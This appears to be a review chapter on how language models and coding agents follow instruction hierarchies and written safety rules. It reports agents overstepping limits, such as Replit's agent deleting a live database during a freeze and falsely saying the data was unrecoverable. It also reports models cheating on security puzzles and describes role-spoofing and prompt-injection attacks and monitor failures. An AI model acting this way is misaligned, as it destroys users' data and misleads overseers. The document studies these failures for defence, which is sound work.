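Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model can always identify the source of a text by finding the most recent reserved token and reading the role name after it. Even a very small network could do this. Yet every model they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, could mistake the source when both the structure and the content of the text contained misleading cues. Some models relied more on structure and others more on content.

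Their explanation is that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to rely on role markers rather than writing style. In normal conversations, text that sounds like a user's message nearly always is one, so a model that judged by style alone would make very few mistakes in training. It would fail only on unusual text that the training data didn't contain. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) likewise found that writing style can outweigh role tags in how a model represents who is speaking.

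Training a model to resist misleading content can leave it vulnerable to misleading structure. Edelman and colleagues showed this first in a small artificial model that initially relied mostly on content. Training it to ignore misleading content made it more sensitive to misleading structure. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, but misleading structure still worked on it. A developer who tests a model only against the cue used in training could wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

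Edelman and colleagues had more success with detection. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. They trained such probes to recognise which role the model had assigned to each piece of text. The software around the model built the conversation, so it can compare the probe's output with the true role and flag any mismatch.

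The probes were trained on conversations made of random tokens, so they could not learn from writing style. They still separated normal conversations from misleading ones almost perfectly, with fewer false alarms on harmless text than earlier methods, and they need very little computing power. The probes don't stop the model from misreading a role, so a developer still has to decide what happens after an alarm. They also require access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models don't have. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag suspicious instructions in Claude Opus 5.

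### When two harmless instructions conflict

A model can correctly identify who wrote each message and still follow the wrong one. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with harmless instructions about language, layout and wording that a program could check and that models reliably follow when nothing contradicts them. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory instructions, such as English or French, capitals or lower case, and more than ten sentences or fewer than five. They gave each instruction in a pair priority in turn, which made 1,200 prompts (100 × 6 × 2).

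Their main measure is the primary obedience rate, the share of replies that satisfy only the instruction with priority. A reply that mixes the two, for example by giving both an English and a French version, counts as satisfying neither. A model that always satisfied the same instruction in each pair, whichever had priority, would score 50 per cent, because each instruction has priority half the time.

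The table shows this rate in per cent, except in the first column, which shows how often the models followed a single instruction without a conflicting one.

| Model | One instruction alone | System against user | Priority stated in system prompt | Priority stated in system prompt, instructions labelled | Priority stated in user message, instructions labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 16.9 | 38.7 | 53.7 |
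| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 37.2 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 33.0 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 44.3 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 70.5 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 36.6 | 71.4 | 75.1 |

In the second column, one instruction was in the system prompt and a conflicting one was in the user's message, and only the role markers indicated which had priority. No model reached 50 per cent. The Qwen and Llama models scored so low that putting an instruction in the system prompt was clearly a disadvantage. However, the user's message also contained the task and came last, so its position may have helped it as much as its role.

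GPT-4o's rise from 47.0 to 71.4 per cent cannot be attributed to a firmer system prompt alone, because the two conditions differed in other ways too. In the higher-scoring condition, the user's message contained both instructions, labelled "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and the system prompt contained only the rule that Constraint 1 took priority. When the system prompt gave priority to "the first constraint provided" and the instructions had no labels, GPT-4o scored 36.6 per cent, so the labels seem to have made most of the difference.

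The system role seems to have contributed nothing to that higher score. Moving the same rule into the user's message and leaving the system prompt empty raised GPT-4o to 75.1 per cent and improved all the other models. A clear sentence about two labelled items worked better than the markers that are supposed to settle such conflicts. Geng and colleagues note that developers often can't use this method because they can't label a user's text before they know what it will be.

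Putting the words "You must always follow this constraint" before the system instruction raised GPT-4o's score from 47.0 to 63.8 per cent and Claude's from 20.3 to 32.6, but Qwen's only from 10.1 to 11.8. Models also had biases that could override the stated order of priority. All six favoured lower case over capitals, for instance. Their replies seldom mentioned that the instructions conflicted. Llama-3.1-70B's did so most often, in a fifth of cases.

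### A broader test, and failures without a conflict

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered more situations, with 3,538 examples of nine tasks that included translation, password checks and tool use. It tested each task in three versions. The reference version put all the instructions in one user message, the aligned version spread compatible instructions over several roles, and the conflict version included a lower-priority message that contradicted a higher-priority one. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the 13 models.

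| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The reference version matters because a model can fail a conflict test by being bad at the task. That doesn't explain Llama-3.1-70B's failure, since it had the best reference score in the table and the worst conflict score. It also lost over 13 points in the aligned version, where every message agreed, so spreading instructions over several roles was enough to make it less accurate.

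GPT-4o did best when instructions conflicted, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. Its adherence to the system prompt still varied widely by task. It scored 99.7 on text classification but only 38.3 on tasks such as translation.

Models can also fail to follow a system prompt when nothing contradicts it. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added up to 20 rules of the form "if the player does this, output that". The user's messages triggered the rules but never contradicted them. All five models tested followed a few rules fairly well, but their scores approached zero as the number of rules rose to 20. Compliance fell in a similar way in Eliav's essays with long lists of rules. The real system prompts in Mu and colleagues' collection contained about five such rules on average.

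The reasoning model o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on this test and on others that required finding a rule among irrelevant text. Its advantage was much smaller on tests that required choosing between conflicting instructions. Finding a rule and giving it priority may therefore be separate problems.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

The models in those 2025 tests are now old. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, studied newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning gives some indication of where a failure began. They divide the task into three steps: identifying the relevant instructions, deciding which has priority, and writing a reply that carries out that decision.

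The study used conflicts from *IHEval* and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the user's contradictory request. A model given a separate evaluator prompt then labelled the first step that went wrong in each failed reply. These labels are informed guesses about the cause, because a model's written reasoning doesn't fully record how it reached its answer.

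The models failed at different steps. When two conflicting instructions about format were close together, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly chose the wrong one. As the distance grew, it increasingly failed to mention the system prompt's instruction at all. Gemma-4-31B-IT failed less often but showed a similar shift. In the safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reached the right decision but didn't follow it in the reply. In one such case, a model's reasoning stated that the answer must not contain a secret code word, but the answer contained it.

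Gemma could stop following even a very simple system prompt rule as the conversation grew longer. Kariyappa and Suh gave it a system prompt that included "Only respond in English", and at the end of the conversation a user asked for the previous reply in French. Gemma stayed in English 61.7 per cent of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet when asked directly whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered correctly almost every time.

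Gemma could evidently still find the rule when prompted to look for it, so the researchers built two monitors that prompt it automatically. An input monitor runs alongside the main reply and checks the conversation for conflicts. If there is a conflict, the software discards the reply, adds a warning and starts again. An output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if the draft breaks a higher-priority instruction. On requests with no conflict, the input monitor increased the median response time by 17 per cent and the output monitor increased it by 48 per cent.

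The output monitor removed 81 to 99 per cent of the violations of format instructions by Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The monitors were less effective when an opponent kept revising its messages in response to the model's replies. In that setting, the input monitor prevented 45 per cent of GPT-5.3's violations and the output monitor prevented 30 per cent.

The input monitor detected the conflict in nearly all of those remaining cases, but its warning is only more text in the conversation, and the model could fail to follow it just as it had failed to follow the system prompt. The output monitor, by contrast, often accepted drafts that broke the rule. With Claude, for instance, it tended to approve refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

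### Changing priority inside the model

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tried to enforce priority without either extra training or extra text. Their method, V-Steer, works on attention heads, the parts of a model that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head produces a weighted sum

output = Σ αₜ × vₜ

where vₜ is the information that token t supplies and αₜ is the attention the head pays to it. V-Steer looks for heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the first token of the reply than the system's does. In those heads it multiplies the information from the system instruction by 3.5 and the information from the user's instruction by 0.25.

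Suppose an attention head gives the system instruction a weight of 0.2 and the user's instruction a weight of 0.6. After steering, their effective weights are 0.7 and 0.15, so the system instruction goes from a third of the user's weight to nearly five times it. The software makes this change once, before the reply begins, and it hardly slows the model down.

The effect was large on Geng and colleagues' conflicts. When one instruction was in the system prompt and a conflicting one was in the user's message, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt rose from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent, and the rate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.2 to 83.2 per cent. Zeng and colleagues also tested how the emphatic sentence "You must always follow this constraint" affected the heads. The pattern of which heads favoured the user stayed almost the same, which may explain why emphasis helped these models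 so little.

The improvement was smaller on *IHEval*, whose conflicts are more varied. The table gives overall scores out of 100 in the conflict version.

| Model | Unchanged | Hierarchy stated in prompt | V-Steer | V-Steer and stated hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
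| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

Stating the hierarchy in the prompt lowered the scores of all three Qwen models and raised Llama's by 3 points. Steering raised every score by at least 17 points, but even the best was only about two-thirds of the maximum. These are fairly small models from 2024, and newer models trained on the hierarchy have much higher baseline scores.

V-Steer also depends on locating the conflicting words. In the main tests on Geng and colleagues' prompts, the software could find them by matching text because the researchers had written the instructions themselves. A simpler version boosts the whole system prompt and weakens the whole user message, which also reduces the model's attention to the question it has to answer. At the standard strength, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the MMLU exam questions from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent. A gentler setting lowered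 the score by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience on the simple conflicts from 6.8 to 60.6 per cent.

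## How reliably agents follow written safety rules

A model can break a rule even when no other message contradicts it. The consequences are most serious with coding agents, which can work for long periods without a person approving each step. Users usually put standing rules in a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and much of the advice about these files concerns layout. One guide, for example, recommends keeping them under about 300 lines, and writers often worry that the agent will overlook a rule in the middle.

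### Length, position and conflicting rules

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this kind of advice with a deliberately easy rule. The configuration file required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) A program could check exactly whether the comment was there. Without a configuration file, the models added it to none of 1,669 functions.

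The study covered 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the percentage of functions that had the comment in each version of the file.

| What varied | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7 and 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0 and 61.8% |
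| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7, 68.2 and 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent and present | 63.7 and 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. For length and conflict, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. They favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for conflict. For position and the number of files, the results rule out effects much larger than 6 percentage points, but not smaller ones.

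The conflict result is surprising because a rule in the second file prohibited exactly this kind of comment inside a function. The length result seems to contradict Eliav's finding that compliance falls as rules accumulate, but Eliav's models had to follow every added rule in the same short essay, whereas McMillan's longer files mostly added ordinary project information. None of those files had thousands of lines.

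The coding task made much more difference than the layout of the file. The agent added the comment to 84.4 per cent of functions when it built a button, but to only 45.1 per cent when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

Compliance also tended to fall during a session. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying) by 5.6 per cent. At that rate, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of complying would have about a 69 per cent chance ten functions later. The real decline was less regular, and one of the three larger tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

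At a rate of about 65 per cent per function, very few sessions with many functions are free of violations. In the main set of 1,150 Sonnet sessions with a configuration file, 394 had no omissions. McMillan's figures imply that at least 378 of these came from two small tasks that usually needed only one function. At most 16 of the 690 sessions on larger tasks, where the agent wrote or changed about 16 functions on average, had no omissions.

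### One rule in several wordings

McMillan used only one wording of the rule. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of nearly the same rule, written for Python. They took 86 tasks from real projects that already had a configuration file and added the rule as the file's last line.

The rule came in four styles. The direct version ordered the agent to add the comment to every function it added or modified. Another version gave the same order and a reason, that an audit system used the comment to find the agent's work. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function". The prohibitive version began with "Never" and banned adding or modifying a function without the comment.

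Each agent attempted each task three times with each version. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every function the agent added or changed had the comment. The researchers ran Qwen Code, another coding agent, with two openly available models.

| Agent and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
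| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In the first three rows, the conditional wording did worse than both the direct order and the order with a reason, and these differences were statistically significant. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed any version. Giving a reason for a rule, as Anthropic advises, made no difference for Opus 5 and coincided with a 22-point drop for Sonnet 5, but it helped gpt-oss. "Never", which people often use for their most serious rules, scored lowest with every model except Opus 5.

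Each style was tested with only one wording, so the style itself may not explain these gaps. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook a conditional rule more easily because they must first judge whether the condition applies. But the direct order and the order with a reason contained the word "every", while the other two versions referred to "a Python function". A session failed if even one comment was missing, so the word "every" could have improved the results by itself. A better experiment would test several wordings of each style, including a conditional rule with "every".

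The study gives some reason to doubt that an "if" makes agents follow a rule more reliably. But the conditional version was an ordinary English sentence, so the study doesn't show how well agents would follow a line of pseudo-code such as `IF action == delete_file THEN refuse`.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more wordings in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, using chat prompts instead of coding agents. Models had to answer 100 short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, depending on the question. The table gives average compliance for eleven models, where N is the required number of words.

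| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Replacing "Do not" with the more emphatic "Never" changed compliance by less than 2 points. Negative wording doesn't fully explain the lower scores, since "Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain instruction. In a separate comparison with nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9 to 36.7 per cent, almost as low as the "avoid" wording.

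However, when the researchers asked for strict JSON instead of a word count, the "avoid" wording did best of the three, at 20.6 per cent compared with 13.1 per cent for the plain request.

People's interpretations of the instructions were little help in predicting these effects. Five readers all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet models followed it 12 points less often than the plain instruction. People who write safety rules therefore can't tell how often a model will obey a rule just from how clear it is.

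### Rules that require restraint

A rule about comments is easy to measure, but how well agents follow it may not predict how well they follow other rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions in real configuration files with 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and those they never followed. Some of this apparent compliance may be coincidence, because an agent might have followed a project's usual practice without the file.

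Safety rules often require an agent to stop or leave something undone, which conflicts with finishing its task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether four agents followed the rules that open-source projects set for work done with AI. Some rules added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI or verifying the work. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the use of AI 37 per cent of the time and verified the work 42 per cent.

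Other rules required the agent to refuse the work or hand it over to a person. None of the four agents ever refused or handed over the work without a reminder.

One reason is that the agents rarely read the rules, opening the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But when the researchers quoted the rule to them, only one agent refused more often, and its refusal rate rose from 0 to just 10 per cent. No agent handed over the work. Quoting the disclosure rule worked much better, raising Sonnet's disclosure rate from 37 to 77 per cent. Refusing presumably meant putting a project's policy above the user's request, so these failures partly reflect a conflict over whose instructions come first.

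An exception may also weaken a prohibition. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studied agents whose stored memory still contained withdrawn instructions. In five scenarios the prompt explicitly prohibited the unsafe action, and agents chose it anyway in 12.9 per cent of trials. Most of the violations came from one scenario, in which agents broke a rule against deleting backups 46.1 per cent of the time. The average for the other four was 4.6 per cent.

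The backup rule was the only one with an exception, which allowed deletion with written approval from the head of information security. It was also the only one where the withdrawn instruction was worded to take precedence, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the higher violation rate. The low violation rates for the other rules don't prove that the written rules worked, because models may refuse some obviously harmful actions without any rule. No agent deleted security logs, for example, and the researchers attribute the low rates in such cases to the models' training.

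Models also seem to follow rules about their final answers better than rules about their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open reasoning models simple instructions about language, length and layout. The models complied 57.3 per cent of the time when an instruction applied to the answer and 15.6 per cent when it applied to the reasoning. Safety rules about how an agent should think before acting may have the same weakness, though the study didn't test such rules.

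### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how prohibiting cheating affected a much larger group of models in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models 23 computer-security puzzles, each with a hidden answer. They counted a model as cheating if it tried to get the answer through a shortcut instead of solving the puzzle. Each model attempted every puzzle under three prompts. One prompt had no rule about cheating, the standard prompt prohibited it in plain sentences, and the strictest prompt added warnings and more detail.

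The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which models attempted to cheat.

| Model | No rule | Standard rule | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 33.0 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

On average, writing the rule down greatly reduced cheating. The models also solved more puzzles without cheating, rising from 26.1 per cent with no rule to 34.4 per cent under the strictest one. Part of the drop in cheating may have occurred because the prompt with no rule never told the models that shortcuts were forbidden.

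The results for single models are much less certain, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance. Opus 4.8's fall from 15 puzzles to none is well beyond that. Gemini 3 Flash's rise from 7 to 16 coincided with unusually long sessions and was not significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted to cheat on three puzzles each time, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

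The strictest prompt began with the word "CRITICAL", stated that the test was monitored, threatened automatic failure and listed the forbidden actions. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show whether the capitals or any other single element helped. Unlike the threats that Meincke and colleagues tested, the threat of failure also told the model something about the task, namely that a correct answer obtained by cheating would not count. To find out what helped, researchers would have to test the elements separately, for instance by keeping the list but dropping the capitals and the threat.

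Even with the strictest prompt, models attempted to cheat in about 43 of 506 cases, and eight models got at least one correct answer by cheating. Seven models used a kind of shortcut that they hadn't used without the rule. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend such prompts as a first layer of protection that takes almost no effort to add, but not as a substitute for restricting what the agents can access.

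### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's live database although its user had forbidden any changes. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze".

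SaaStr later wrote in its own account that the agent repeatedly changed code during the freeze despite explicit instructions, including eleven warnings in capitals. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. When questioned, the agent said it had panicked after some queries returned no results. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible story about an earlier action without any reliable record of why it happened.

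This incident shows that an agent can break a clear rule even after its user has repeated and emphasised it. One incident isn't enough to conclude that capitals are useless, because nobody knows what the agent would have done with eleven warnings in lower case, or with none.

The rule failed so badly because no software enforced it. Development work and live data shared one database, which the agent could access directly. SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit at the time. In response, Replit gave each app separate development and live databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Masad wrote that separating the databases was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically", which rewording the warnings could not have done.

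### How failures add up

A rule that an agent usually follows can still fail quickly when the agent works every day. Claude Opus 5's best result in the test by Tsuchida and colleagues was compliance in 78 per cent of sessions. If three sessions are independent, the chance that the agent follows the rule in all of them is

0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47,

or about 47 per cent. The table gives the results for other rates and longer runs of sessions.

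| Compliance per session | 3 sessions without a violation | 10 sessions | 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 47% | 8% | below 0.1% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Real sessions are not always independent. If an agent always followed the rule on 78 per cent of tasks and never on the others, someone who repeated the same task three times would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing no violations, compared with 47 per cent for someone who gave it three unrelated tasks.

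By the same arithmetic, a large average improvement may not be enough. In the cheating experiment, the strictest prompt prevented roughly three quarters of the attempts. An agent that attempted to cheat on 8.5 per cent of tasks, independently each time, would still have a 59 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten tasks, compared with 98 per cent with no rule. The prompt would be well worth using if each violation did a little harm, but it would not be enough if a single violation could do irreparable damage.

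A missing code comment is a minor failure that a program can find and a person can repair, but deleting the only copy of a customer database can't be undone. To have a 99 per cent chance of no violation in 1,000 sessions, an agent would have to break a rule less than about once in 100,000 sessions.

It would also be very hard to show by testing that an agent was this reliable. When a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testers would therefore need about 300,000 sessions without a failure. After 15 perfect runs, the number Dhuri had in each condition at a boundary, the failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent.

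### What permissions change

The operating system enforces file permissions using a record of which accounts may read or change each file. When an agent tries to change a file, the system checks this record and rejects the attempt if the agent's account lacks permission, whether the agent overlooked a written rule, misread it or reasoned its way around it.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) draws a useful distinction between a violation attempt, when an agent chooses a prohibited action, and a realised violation, when that action takes effect. The chance of a realised violation is

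P(realised violation) = P(attempt) × P(attempt succeeds).

A written rule can only make an agent less likely to attempt a violation, whereas a permission system mainly makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent attempts a violation in 33 per cent of tasks and the permission system lets through one attempt in 100. About 0.33 per cent of tasks then end in an actual violation. If a written rule cuts attempts to 8.5 per cent of tasks, that figure falls to about 0.09 per cent. Using both is therefore better than using either alone, but the permission system makes the larger difference.

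In Dhuri's experiment, the software gate blocked 11 forbidden requests, all from one agent. Forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of the 45 runs with a neutral file and no gate. Because of an error, the test script never ran the rules file without the gate at these boundaries, so the study can't show how well the file would have worked alone.

Permissions protect only what someone has remembered to restrict. Dhuri's test software accidentally left access keys for four AI companies where the agents could read them. The gate had no rule about the keys, and one agent printed them all, though nobody misused them.

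Software also can't distinguish many harmful actions from permitted ones. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that a network control can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address, but can't by itself stop the agent from sending too much information to an approved one. Similarly, an agent that cleans up old files needs permission to delete, and the operating system can't determine which files are obsolete. The agent has to judge that, perhaps with the help of a written rule.

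When an agent needs a dangerous permission, its owner can limit the damage by requiring a person's confirmation and keeping backups that the agent's account can't reach. The startup PocketOS had neither protection in April 2026, when an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting service accepted the deletion without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one command erased both.

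## System prompts as a tool of oversight

Training and the system prompt are the main ways companies influence whether a chatbot gives slanted or offensive answers. File permissions can't prevent such answers, though they can keep an agent away from a database. Anyone can read a system prompt once it is public, so people outside the companies have begun to use it for oversight too.

A developer who edits a system prompt to steer a model needs the edit to change the model's behaviour as intended. A journalist who reads the prompt to learn how the model should behave needs the prompt to have its intended effect and the published text to be the text in use. A regulator or government buyer who accepts the prompt as evidence of compliance needs the same two things, and some assurance that nothing else in the system counteracts the prompt.

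### The Grok episodes of 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag it on the social network X. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that in mid-May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit made to the prompt on 14 May. In a statement that IT-Online quotes, the company said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process.

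xAI described the instruction instead of quoting it, so it is hard to tell whether Grok applied a narrow instruction too widely or correctly followed a broad one. That month Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

The July episode is more informative because xAI identified the sentences it blamed. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added lines to Grok's published prompt. In one, it instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. In another, it instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

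Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line, but xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had brought back a set of retired instructions, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI looked for the cause with ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which part matters, and blamed three passages:

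- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to "Reflect that in your response".
- The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

Only the first of these is about politics. The other two are ordinary style advice, but xAI found that they led Grok to adopt the hatred in a thread instead of declining to respond. All three were in plain English without capitals or tags, and one spelled "don't" as "dont".

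The timing supports xAI's account, since the "politically incorrect" line was in place before the update and the worst replies came after the update. But both sets of instructions were active on 8 July and may have reinforced each other. xAI's statement gives no figures for how often each passage produced a bad reply. The company also had a reason to prefer an explanation in which deleting a few lines would fix the problem. Training may also have contributed. An expert told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X.

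The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a more systematic test. New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

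By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the newspaper passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). This is weak evidence of an overall shift to the right. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time even if each answer were equally likely to move either way. However, answers on government and the economy tended to move right, while those on social issues tended to move left. A business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts mattered, although that version may have differed in other ways.

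Together, the episodes are good evidence that a few short sentences can change a model's behaviour strongly and in ways their writers did not want. They don't show how often this happens, because Grok writes a great many replies and people shared the worst ones. The episodes can therefore fit with the finding that coding agents often ignore clear rules, because an instruction can cause some terrible replies even if the model doesn't follow it reliably.

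### Cheap, readable and quick to change

The case for steering by prompt is mostly practical. Changing a prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune. It is also much cheaper than retraining, and xAI could remove the retired instructions soon after finding them. People can also read and argue about a prompt's wording, which they can't do with the billions of numbers in a model's weights.

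But employees can introduce a problem into a system prompt as quickly as they can fix one. In February 2025, three months before the "white genocide" replies, an xAI employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several changes to the prompt of the "Ask Grok" feature within one week, and notes that users can't normally see such changes or their effects. As a result, users may mistake the effect of a prompt for a fixed trait of the model.

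Speed helps most when a developer can check just as quickly whether the model follows the new sentence as intended.

### What outsiders can learn from a published prompt

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat apps in August 2024, starting with three models (Willison, 2024). The prompts show in the company's own words what it wants from Claude, including how it should discuss contested topics. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions, so someone who reads the published prompt and then tries Claude with web search on is testing a different prompt. Anthropic's updates to the prompt also don't apply when developers use Claude through the API.

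xAI promised to publish its prompts after the May episode. Its collection on GitHub, a site for sharing code, covers the chat assistant and the bot on X. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the files as templates in a format called Jinja. Such templates can contain gaps for software to fill and passages that it includes only under certain conditions, so the text that reaches the model may differ from one chat to another.

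The July episode showed that xAI's published prompts could be incomplete. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending the politically correct never appeared in their history. On 8 July, a careful reader of those files would have found the "politically incorrect" line but not this sentence, which xAI later blamed for the episode. Willison urged xAI to replace its manual publishing with automatic updates. That would remove the delay, but it might still miss instructions that other code adds. To verify that the published text is complete, an auditor would have to compare it with logs of what the model actually received.

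Asking a model for its system prompt is an unreliable way to learn what the prompt contains. In the same post, Willison relayed a report that an expensive version of Grok refused to reveal its prompt. He later added two less sinister possible explanations. The display may have failed to show XML tags in the prompt, or the model may have found ordinary Grok's prompt by searching the web.

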